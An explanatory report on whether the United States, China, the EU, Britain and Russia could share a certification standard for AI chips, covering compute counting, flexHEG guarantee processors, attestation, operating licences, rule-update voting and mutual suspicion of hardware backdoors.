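# Whether rival states can share a standard for certifying AI chips without giving up a lead

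## The proposal and the question it raises

Certifying AI chips to a common standard is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Rival governments would agree on one technical specification for the processors that train and run large AI models. They would check each other's chip factories and data centres, and accept signed reports from certified chips as evidence that everyone is keeping to shared limits. Each government would still run its own AI programme. Supporters think this could give rivals the reassurance of an arms treaty without requiring them to open their laboratories to each other. The question is whether a state that leads in AI could join without losing its lead.

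Most discussion of the idea is about the United States and China. Adding the European Union, the United Kingdom and Russia makes the question harder, because the five start from very unequal positions.

### AI chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Most AI chips are in data centres, where operators connect thousands of them to work on a single task. Compute is the amount of calculation available to an AI programme. The size of a job is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication.

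A government that knows how many chips its rival owns can estimate the largest training run the rival could have completed by a given date. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. Ten thousand chips then deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 290 days. With a hundred thousand chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

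Software and ideas are harder to limit than chips. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, and an engineer can memorize an algorithm and take it abroad. A chip is in one place at a time, draws power, and comes from one of a handful of factories whose customers are on record. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues base their case for hardware on this difference, arguing that because compute is physical, states can place verifiable controls on it more easily than on data or algorithms. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), likewise called compute one of the most promising places to check what leading developers do, partly because they need it.

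The count will never be perfect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed US–Chinese agreement, estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In a stock of ten million, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, enough at the rates above to finish the 10²⁶ run in under three weeks. Counting limits how much compute a state can hide, but it doesn't settle how much hidden compute the other states can tolerate.

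### A signed report in place of trust

Counting a state's chips shows what it could have done with them, but an agreement also needs evidence of what it did. Governments that provide this evidence face what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance also seems to make the open state less secure. For example, an inspector who reads a rival's training code to confirm that a run stayed under a limit also learns what the code contains.

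A referee could solve this if both sides showed it everything and it told each of them only whether the other had complied. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with such access. They propose building the referee into the hardware instead. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts a small security chip (the guarantee processor) next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing.

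The device would use attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about what a device is or has done. If each training run were limited to 10²⁶ operations, the guarantee processors on all the chips in a run would count the operations, combine their counts and sign one statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The signing key would stay inside the casing, so the owner could not forge the statement, but anyone with the matching public key could check it. A rival government would learn that the run stayed under the limit, but not by how much or how the model works.

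Under this proposal, the rival no longer has to trust the owner, but it still has to trust that the device matches its published design, that the factory added nothing, and that nobody has opened the casing since. Petrie and colleagues accept that an early version would not be fully trustworthy, because no international body would have monitored the chips' production.

The engineering is also young. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative, and observed that policy proposals rely on such mechanisms even though engineers have not examined most of them.

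### The argument in steps

The case for a shared standard has the following steps, in order, each followed by a label showing whether engineers or governments would have to make it true.

1. Each state keeps its own AI programme, with its own models, staff and data centres. (Political)
2. Each state would accept some shared limits on AI if its rivals kept to them, and each fears that its rivals will break them. (Political)
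3. The AI work that worries states most needs large numbers of AI chips, and states can find nearly all of those chips. (Technical)
4. A certified chip can give a true report of its use even when its owner is a government that wants a false one. (Technical)
5. The report can show compliance without showing secrets. (Technical)
6. States that have checked the design, the factories and the data centres will believe the reports, and will act when a report is missing or shows a breach. (Political)
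7. So every state gains assurance about its rivals, and none falls behind them. (Political)

The proposal depends on states being willing to accept limits, which Petrie and colleagues do not take for granted. They assume that AI could prove as dangerous as nuclear weapons technology, and they think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless the major states come to believe that.

The conclusion joins two claims, and the argument supports only the first. If everything above it holds, states do gain assurance, but some may still fall behind. A state can have perfect proof that its rival is keeping to a limit and still lose ground, if the limit greatly slows the state but not the rival. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman raises this objection to a recent plan for a US–Chinese agreement. He argues that Washington and Beijing might both fear uncontrolled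 AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites with military links, which better chips do not settle.

### Three ways to cede a lead

A lead is one state's advantage over another in AI, whether in compute, months of progress or bargaining power. Suppose State A owns 900,000 AI chips and State B owns 300,000 of the same kind. State A leads by three to one in compute, and it could lose ground in three different ways by signing on to a shared certification standard.

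A state's lead can also shrink if it loses secrets. Suppose state A has three times as much compute as its rival, and a training method that gets the same result from half the compute. Its effective lead is six to one. If the rival learns the method from an inspector or a carelessly designed report, the lead falls back to three to one, even though no chips have changed hands. Petrie and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid verification that relies on openness, which could speed the transfer of technology between competitors and make a race worse.

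**Losing relative speed.** Suppose certification slows a chip by 10%. If both states certify everything, A has the equivalent of 810,000 chips and B has the equivalent of 270,000, so the ratio is still three to one. If only A certifies, the ratio falls to 2.7 to one. The limits in the agreement may matter more than this slowdown. A cap on the size of any training run, set at the largest run B could manage anyway, would restrict only A. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that under such a cap the state with more compute could still use its surplus to run AI research assistants that improve its algorithms.

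**Losing leverage or the option to leave.** State A could keep its secrets and its pace but still end up weaker because it has given up a threat or a way out. Under a verification-only agreement, in which chips report on their use but block nothing, a state can leave by ceasing to report. A ruleset agreement is harder to leave because its chips block computations that break jointly signed rules, and in the flexHEG design they might need a newly signed update about every three months to keep running. A state whose signature counts towards that update has leverage over its rivals' data centres. Petrie and colleagues regard the difficulty of leaving as a merit, since weaker states could then rely on the promises of stronger ones, but the stronger states may see it as a loss.

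Later sections test each of these losses separately.

### Who holds the supply chain

The option to leave is worth more to a state that can make its own chips. Such a state could gradually quit even a ruleset agreement, as Petrie and colleagues concede, by going back to producing uncertified chips, but a state without a chip industry could not. No country, however, makes a leading AI chip entirely by itself. One company designs the chip, another prints its circuits onto silicon in a fabrication plant, and others supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The plant also depends on lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon.

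| Stage | Main companies | Position of the five parties |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States), Huawei (China) | US lead, Chinese alternative |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Intel (United States), SMIC (China) | Leading producer outside the five |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Largest producers outside the five |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Inside the European Union |

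The United States has the broadest position, and its legal reach extends well beyond its own factories. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, the Foreign Direct Product Rule stops companies abroad from selling Chinese chipmakers products that use American components, tools or software. The Center for AI Safety claims that the United States also controls 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though the figure is undated and comes from a campaign against selling advanced chips to China. If that is roughly right, the United States has about three times the capacity of all other countries combined and would give up the most under any agreement that equalizes compute.

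China is the only other party with both chip designers and a large chip manufacturer of its own. The European Union's position is narrow but strong because ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips.

Taiwan and South Korea are the awkward cases because neither is among the five. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an assessment of security at American AI laboratories, AI chips are largely fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and moving that work to the United States would take years. The Astral Codex Ten post treats this as a minor difficulty because it sees the relevant companies as being in the United States, China or closely controlled client states. That is a big assumption for an agreement that could put Chinese inspectors inside a Taiwanese factory while Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, though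 it may be a fair account of export rules.

The United Kingdom has little of the AI chip supply chain. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, points to Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs appear in many advanced AI chips, and to British work in photonics and compound semiconductors. None of these gives Britain a plant that could make a leading AI chip, and ministers do not intend to build the whole chain. The plan is backed by a little over £1.1 billion of public and private money. Of this, £750 million is for a single supercomputer for researchers, including £400 million for specialised chips. Britain's most relevant strength for a certification standard is hardware security, for which the plan adds an £18 million research programme. Britain could plausibly help design a guarantee processor, but it could not threaten to make its own AI chips if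 the talks went badly.

Russia is weaker still, with no plant that can make a modern AI chip and no designer comparable to Huawei. The Center for AI Safety notes that American chips have turned up in Russian military equipment recovered in Ukraine, which suggests that Russia depends on foreign supply even for its weapons. Its bargaining power comes from its nuclear arsenal. Aarne and Petrie consider whether a lagging nuclear power could use its weapons to press for a better deal, and expect its negotiating position to weaken as the technological gap grows.

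The usual reason for starting with chips is that supply is concentrated in a few factories, which are easier to watch than many. But according to *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to check chip production, this concentration, along with the complexity of the process, also makes it hard to verify that a finished chip contains only what it should. States can count the chips that leave TSMC without being able to tell whether anything has been added to them.

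### Where the idea came from

The flexHEG idea began with David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set out the concept that August. Its drafters hoped to show convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. They also hoped that chips able to check compliance on the spot would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspectors.

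On 23 August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues followed with an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), which described the device as a substitute for the missing trusted third party and proposed that a quorum of authorised parties sign every change to its rules. They expected the research to take several years and were unsure how secure the result would be. Others soon proposed institutions to accompany the hardware. That October, TCA's proposal *Building Governance-Support Systems for Global AI Governance* (2024) linked flexHEG to an international certification body that TCA was already promoting.

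ARIA then commissioned three reports, dated April 2025. The first, by Petrie and colleagues, was an overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covered the engineering, and the third report, by Aarne and Petrie, covered the use of the device between states. By then the hope of doing without inspectors had gone. Aarne and Petrie want a registry of chips, random on-site inspections, staff posted inside factories, and intelligence agencies watching for cheating. They write that a system could do without a registry only if casings never failed, chips blocked every violation, and uncertified chips were not a concern, which is very unlikely when states first come to rely on it. The need for inspectors matters for rival states because each would have to let people from another country look around inside its own.

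The most ambitious version so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit known for its forecast *AI 2027*. Timewell, a Japanese site, dates the release of *AI 2040* to 9 July 2026. The nonprofit calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Under it, the United States and China would track nearly all chips, move them into data centres open to each other's auditors, and hold back superintelligence until 2040.

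No one is known to have proposed a standard shared by the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Russia. The flexHEG reports refer to key states and blocs but give no definitive list. Plan A is a deal between two powers, which other countries join later as observers with almost no vote. The supply chain would leave Britain and Russia in roughly that position anyway.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's planners expect China to sign partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Such a tie would end the United States' lead.

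## What the certificate should promise

Negotiators would first have to settle what a certificate on an AI chip guarantees. It could guarantee only the chip's identity, or it could go as far as guaranteeing that the chip cannot run forbidden work. Stronger guarantees take more control away from the owner, and under the strongest, rival governments could stop the owner's data centres. The flexHEG device is a useful place to start because its designers meant it to support the full range of guarantees.

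### Inside a flexHEG device

A flexHEG device puts an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne recommend first developing a version in which the guarantee processor sits on the data path between the chip and the rest of the data centre. There it can read the traffic between chips, copy parts of the chip's memory, and compare what it reads with the chip's power draw, which is hard to fake without physical changes. Petrie and Aarne would build the processor into the network card that connects each chip to the others, since an outside firm could replace that card without redesigning the chip.

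The guarantee processor also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. This protects the owner's secrets in transit and gives the processor a reliable record of which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between Nvidia H100 chips would take about 3% of each chip's computing power.

The enclosure protects the signing key and the wiring between the guarantee processor and the AI chip. If the chips only report on their use, the enclosure just has to show that someone has opened it. If they also block forbidden work, the enclosure has to destroy the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors through its circuits, before the owner can bypass the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely. Petrie and Aarne think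 governments could probably defeat the best enclosures available in 2025, though at an unknown cost per device.

### Proving a limit without showing the model

A signed statement that a training run stayed under 10²⁶ operations depends on a count kept across many chips. Petrie and Aarne describe how the devices could keep it:

1. Each guarantee processor sets its counter to zero and counts the operations its own chip performs.
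2. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip that has contributed so far, with a count for each.
3. The receiving processor merges that list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a processor adds up the list and signs a statement that the total is below 10²⁶.

The list has a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running total would reach 5,000 because the first chip would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000. A list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips already exchange. The rival sees the signed statement but not the list.

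The weak point is data from outside the cluster. A laboratory could stop just below the limit, export the partly trained model, and bring it back disguised as training data for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor either vouch for incoming data or confirm that it is at least three months old. Splitting a run of 10²⁷ operations into ten parts would then require nine three-month waits, or more than two years in total. A laboratory could also train several smaller networks separately and join them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues expect this to produce a worse model than one large run, and would set the limit lower to allow for it.

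Proving that *no* run broke the limit takes more work, because the owner has to account for everything its chips did. At the rates used earlier, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ useful operations a year. If the owner left 8% of that unexplained, the gap could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations. Even a complete account covers only the data centres a state has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden ones as a separate task.

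### Five promises

The possible promises, from least to most demanding, are:

| Promise | What a rival learns | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Its identity and software version | Secrecy about the certified chips it presents |
| It is where it is registered | Its rough location, or only that it is in an allowed area | The freedom to move chips unnoticed |
| It kept a true log | Little until an auditor opens the log, then possibly a great deal | The ability to change its story later |
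| A training run stayed under a limit | Yes or no | The option of breaking the limit in secret |
| It will refuse forbidden work | That the agreed rules are in force | Final control over its own chips |

For the first promise, the chip signs a fresh random number with its private key, and the rival checks the signature against a list of public keys from the factory.

The second relies on timing. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. Petrie and colleagues expect this to identify the country in most cases. The device could also do the timing itself and sign only a statement that it is in an allowed area, which would suit a state that wants to hide the address of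 a military site.

To keep a true log, the device copies its memory at random moments and stores a hash of each copy, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. The owner keeps the copies and, if auditors later ask, must produce data that match the hashes, along with the program code that leads from one copy to the next. Recording every instruction as well would generate about a gigabyte a second in a cluster of 100,000 chips, or 86 terabytes a day. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the owner could keep the log sealed unless there is an incident, or release it after a delay, when its secrets are worth less.

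Auditors would have to read even an accurate log to determine whether the work was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which explores how to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust, does not address that question. A signed statement that a run stayed under a limit is harder to engineer but reveals much less than a log, so a state worried about its secrets may prefer it.

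The agreement would still have to define the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that negotiators could set it as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and would have to list the types of chip it covers. Neither measure shows what methods a laboratory used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a state that develops banned methods on a small secret cluster, then uses them in a full training run on its large monitored cluster. The proposed check, an automated review of the training code, is much harder than counting operations.

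Under the last promise, the guarantee processor blocks any operation that would take a run over the limit. This works only for rules that a chip can check. For example, the processor cannot check whether a user searching for flaws in a computer system means to repair them or exploit them.

There is also a halfway option, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. The owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, and other states can verify that it has done so. The commitment expires at the end of the period unless the owner renews it.

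### Reporting breaches or blocking them

A verification-only agreement uses the first four promises, and a ruleset agreement adds the fifth. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-only agreement, which reports breaches, would probably be more stable than a ruleset agreement, which blocks them. Any state can break a verification-only agreement at once, but its rivals' chips are also unrestricted, so they can respond as soon as they find out. Under a ruleset, a state that finds a way round the rules competes against rivals who are still bound by them.

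They use a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. If *p* is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement would otherwise win, breaking it pays when

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1.

With their example values of *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 10%, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if *q* is above 74%. If quick detection under a verification-only agreement keeps *q* at 55%, breaking it is worth 0.74, and the state stays in. If a secret escape from a ruleset raises *q* to 85%, breaking the agreement is worth 1.15, and the state leaves.

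Those two values of *q* are only illustrations. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, makes breaking the agreement look less tempting than it would be. The result also depends on fast detection. If a breach lasting a few hours could decide the contest, reports would come too late and blocking would be safer, although Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible in 2025 that such a short breach could be decisive.

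The verification-only version also carries a risk, because if it collapses, every party will have large data centres that it can immediately use for whatever the agreement prohibited. A ruleset would slow the resulting race and give weaker states a lasting say over how stronger ones use AI.

### Who signs the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software, so changing them requires installing a signed update. In the basic scheme in Appendix A of Aarne and Petrie's report, the approvers are a small group of major states or blocs, and all of them must sign the update.

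Unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it. But if all five parties were approvers, Britain and Russia would have the same veto as the United States and China, and the rules could be no stricter than the most relaxed of the five would accept.

The alternative is a supermajority, in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes. With one vote each and a threshold of three, the United States, the European Union and Britain could pass a rule that slows the chips used mainly in China. A threshold of four would protect China unless Russia joined the other three, but the United States could still lose to the other four. A state can block an update alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. (The report's own figure, *n* − *k*, is one vote too few.)

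Votes could also be unequal. Suppose the United States and China have three each, the European Union two, and Britain and Russia one each, and a decision needs eight of the ten. The United States and China could then each veto a decision alone, while the European Union would need Britain or Russia to help block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto in some form.

Updates expire so that an owner who prefers the old rules can't ignore the new ones. Without expiry, a state could also delay an update until its rivals had installed it, and temporarily be the only one able to do what the new rules forbid. In the basic scheme, a clock in each device counts down to the update's expiry, which might be after one month for early versions and three months for later ones. If nothing replaces the update by then, the device locks.

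A failed negotiation could therefore shut down every certified data centre. To prevent this, the scheme lets some fraction of the approvers extend the current version. With five approvers, suppose that an extension takes *m* signatures:

- Any *m* states could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for themselves.
- Any 6 − *m* states could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

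If one signature is enough, any one state can secretly grant an extension, but a shutdown requires all five to refuse to sign. If all five signatures are needed, secret extensions become very difficult, but any one state can force a shutdown by refusing to sign. No value of *m*, the number of signatures required, avoids both problems.

Aarne and Petrie propose two remedies for secret extensions. Chips could attest to the version they are running, although a state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Governments could also keep their signing keys inside guarantee processors that number everything they sign and cannot issue two conflicting versions. How that would work is still a research question.

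Devices could also switch to fallback rules when an update expires, instead of locking. These rules might permit any work on small clusters with slow outside connections, as well as approved jobs such as running a model the parties consider safe. Businesses could then keep using existing AI systems during a dispute, but research on the most advanced models would stop. Nobody could force owners to install a correction to these rules, so a loophole might be permanent. Aarne and Petrie think fallback rules would be too difficult to build into the first devices.

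### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed permission, usually with an expiry date, that a chip needs to run. An off-switch has to work by withholding this licence because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any stop signal.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit controls an essential piece of logic and sends out a random number for the licensing authority to sign. A valid signature adds to the circuit's allowance, which falls with every operation. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

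The same design makes the owner more dependent on the authority. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a data centre would need new licences after a blackout. If every copy of the signing keys were destroyed, the chips would never run again, so Petrie wants backups in several places.

How much power this gives to rivals depends on who can issue a licence. If any one of the five governments can license any chip, each can keep its own data centres running, and shutting one down would require all five to refuse. If a licence takes three signatures, any three governments can block the other two by not signing. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. With licences, following that advice means requiring fewer signatures, because the enforcement action is a refusal to sign.

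Licences could also help with missing chips. A government that says it has lost 5,000 chips may have moved them to a secret data centre. If its rivals could confirm that nobody had issued licences for those chips, they would have less reason to worry. But Petrie and colleagues warn that proving a licence was never issued is harder than proving that one was.

### A state that escapes and blocks the repair

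A ruleset fails worst when a state can secretly escape the rules and also holds a veto over them. Suppose State A has 900,000 chips, State B has 300,000, and the rules stop every training run at 10²⁶ operations. Both states must sign every update and every extension, and each update lasts three months. State B then finds a software flaw that frees all its chips from the limit at once.

At the rates used earlier, B can finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 96 days. A has three times as many chips, but its own devices limit its runs to a tenth of that size. When A finds out, it needs an update that releases its chips from the limit, and B refuses to sign it. If B also refuses to extend the current version, A's chips lock within three months, possibly before B's run has finished. B loses nothing by refusing, because its own chips no longer need the signature.

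Aarne and Petrie recognise this danger and say that its mere possibility could make a ruleset unacceptable to many key states. The safeguards in their Appendix A address only part of it. If an extension needed only one signature, A could keep its data centres running, but only under the old limit. The fallback rules would leave A with even less. Numbered signatures would stop B from signing two conflicting versions, but B is refusing to sign anything. Version reports might expose B earlier, unless the flaw also lets B falsify them.

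A supermajority would do more, because with five parties the other four could release their own chips without B's consent. A veto protects a state from hostile rules, but it would also let B block that release after escaping the rules itself. If B were the United States or China, however, it would have had to give up its veto when it joined, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist that.

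Binding commitments look like a better answer. When a commitment expires, the state is free to leave instead of facing a shutdown, so A would be trapped only until its current commitment ran out. With three-month commitments, B could gain at most three months. But every state could also leave every three months, which makes the arrangement much closer to a verification-only agreement.

### Leaving by making uncertified chips

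A state with its own chip industry could also leave by going back to uncertified chips. Aarne and Petrie note that this would happen slowly enough to give the other parties a chance to react.

How much warning rivals get depends on how fast a state makes chips. By the earlier arithmetic, it takes about 100,000 chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. A state making 10,000 a month would need ten months to build that many, so rivals who noticed after the first month would have nine months' warning. If it made 50,000 a month, they would have one month. Without inspectors at the factories, rivals might get no warning at all.

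The warning time also depends on where the guarantee processor is. If it is on a separate network card, the manufacturer can fit an ordinary card instead, but if it is part of the AI chip, the state needs a new chip design. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major design changes take Nvidia about three years, though removing one component might be quicker.

In the early years, states could withdraw without making new chips, because they would still have their old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work. Aarne and Petrie also mention deliberately dividing the supply chain so that no state could make chips alone. That would slow withdrawal, but the United States and China would have to accept some of the dependence that Britain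 and Russia already have.

### What exists in 2026

Current products have some of the parts but not the whole device. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power. They are a weak basis for a treaty because engineers designed them for debugging and the firmware gives access to them. Cloud companies also keep usage records that could support domestic rules, but a rival government would have to trust the companies to report them accurately.

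Attestation is further along. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described some versions of on-chip security as commonplace. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip is processing them, can sign statements about the software the chip has loaded. In April 2025 the early-access version worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Developers had also built a prototype that tests a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner. Another prototype, for flexHEG, monitors power use.

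The more demanding promises depend on mechanisms that have been designed but not built. Ansari puts treaty-grade counting of operations in the "requires R&D" category, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie's off-switch is also only a proposal. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to come into use. On that estimate, a programme starting now would finish between spring 2032 and autumn 2034.

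Petrie and Aarne think that adding devices to existing chips could be faster, taking two to four years if the parts fit together easily. Their estimates for the individual projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, within a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for anything built into the chip.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and add-on checks until research advances substantially. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could provide some assurance sooner. An agreement signed in the next few years could reasonably require a certificate to cover a chip's identity and rough location, and perhaps a log. Any limit on training runs would depend on auditors reading that log, which would put secrets at risk.

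## Agreeing on a chip design that rivals can trust

Other governments will believe a chip's certificate only if they trust the guarantee processor that signs the chip's reports. The processor's maker could have hidden a backdoor in it, a feature that lets the maker spy on the device, disable it or falsify its reports. If so, a valid signature doesn't prove that a report is true.

### Why states suspect each other's chips

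If an American company designed the guarantee processor, Beijing would worry that the processors in Chinese data centres could copy secrets, or shut the AI chips down on Washington's orders. It would also worry that those in American data centres could understate what the Americans were doing. A Chinese design would give Washington the same two worries, so neither government can solve the problem by offering its own processor to everyone.

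Testing doesn't solve the problem either. A test shows that the chip responds correctly to the inputs tested, but a hidden function could stay inactive until the chip receives one particular input. If that input is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a laboratory trying a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all.

Experts can read the design files instead, but they would also have to show that the factory built what the files describe. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, cites researchers who altered a chip during fabrication without adding a circuit or changing the layout. The alteration was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya is also the lead author of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster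 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues. They concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Governments can also point to past cases. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Cryptographers soon suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted a weakness in it. Leaked documents strengthened the suspicion in 2013, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. Aarne and Petrie cite it and the older DES cipher as standards that the NSA may have deliberately weakened, though they call this speculation. They expect such weaknesses to be even harder to spot in a tamper-resistant casing, because the science of physical defences is less mature than cryptography.

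In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. A certified chip might also include location checks and remote shutdown, so to join a shared standard, Beijing would have to accept openly, under joint control, much of what it objected to in the H20.

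### Three routes to a shared design

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with a quick interim standard based on existing technology. For the permanent design, they describe three routes that the parties could combine.

The cheapest approach is to scrutinise an existing design. Companies already sell plenty of security chips and tamper-resistant casings, so engineers could start at once. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that most of these products would be secure enough. The manufacturers designed them for commercial customers, not to withstand attacks by a hostile government, and often compromise on security testing to release chips before their competitors. The security features may also be so closely tied to one company's processors that other manufacturers could not copy them. Open-source projects avoid some of these problems. OpenTitan, for example, publishes a security chip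 design that any government's experts can read. Such projects have little money, but governments could easily fund them.

A published design could still contain a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie propose a detailed international review in which the designers have to justify every choice they made. Governments that are still suspicious after the review could design the device together from the beginning. If one delegation proposed an unusual constant for an encryption routine and couldn't explain why it was better than the alternatives, the others could refuse it. Joint design would make it much harder to slip in a backdoor, though it would not prove that there is none.

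The third route is for governments that can't cooperate even to that extent. Each bloc would design and manufacture its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. Everything would pass through the two processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Forging a report would then require both blocs to cheat in the same way. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the device, as long as they didn't think the blocs were colluding. The mechanism that compares the outputs would still need a protective enclosure that everyone trusts, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

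Duplicating parts costs money. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security overhead rising from 5% to 10% of an AI chip's cost, an increase they don't think would be fatal. If a chip costs $30,000, its security parts would cost $3,000 instead of $1,500. State A, with the 900,000 chips from the earlier example, would pay an extra $1.35 billion, and State B, with 300,000, would pay an extra $450 million. Both would pay in proportion to the chips they own, so the expense alone would not reduce A's three-to-one lead.

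Sabotage is a more serious problem for this route. Requiring the processors' outputs to match stops one bloc from forging a report, but it also lets either bloc lock the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The danger grows with the number of suppliers. If all five parties insisted on contributing a processor, each adding 5% overhead, the total would reach 25%, and any one of them could disable the device. Aarne and Petrie think the approach works best with two blocs, which would leave Britain and Russia relying on someone else's processor.

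Rival states would agree on different parts of the device in different ways. For the guarantee processor, an existing design that they check afterwards may be good enough, because engineers can prove mathematically that its logic and software match a specification. The enclosure may need a new joint design, because existing casings may be too weak and physical defences are much harder to verify with that kind of proof.

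Each bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would have a strong reason to make them hard to open. This wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that built its rival's processors could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

### The case that no shared chip is possible

Cankaya thinks researchers should give low priority to making general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust. His main evidence comes from nuclear arms control, which faced a similar problem. An inspector who measures the radiation from a warhead can confirm that it is real, but the measurements also reveal how it is built. American laboratories therefore developed devices with an "information barrier", which analyse the measurements internally and show the inspector only a yes or a no. Both sides have to trust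 the device, the host to be sure that it leaks nothing else and the inspector to be sure that the answer is correct.

Cankaya describes two of them. CIVET ran jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect fully. TRIS used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment of this kind from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, but never put it into service. American and Russian inspectors did use simpler radiation detectors under the New START treaty, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

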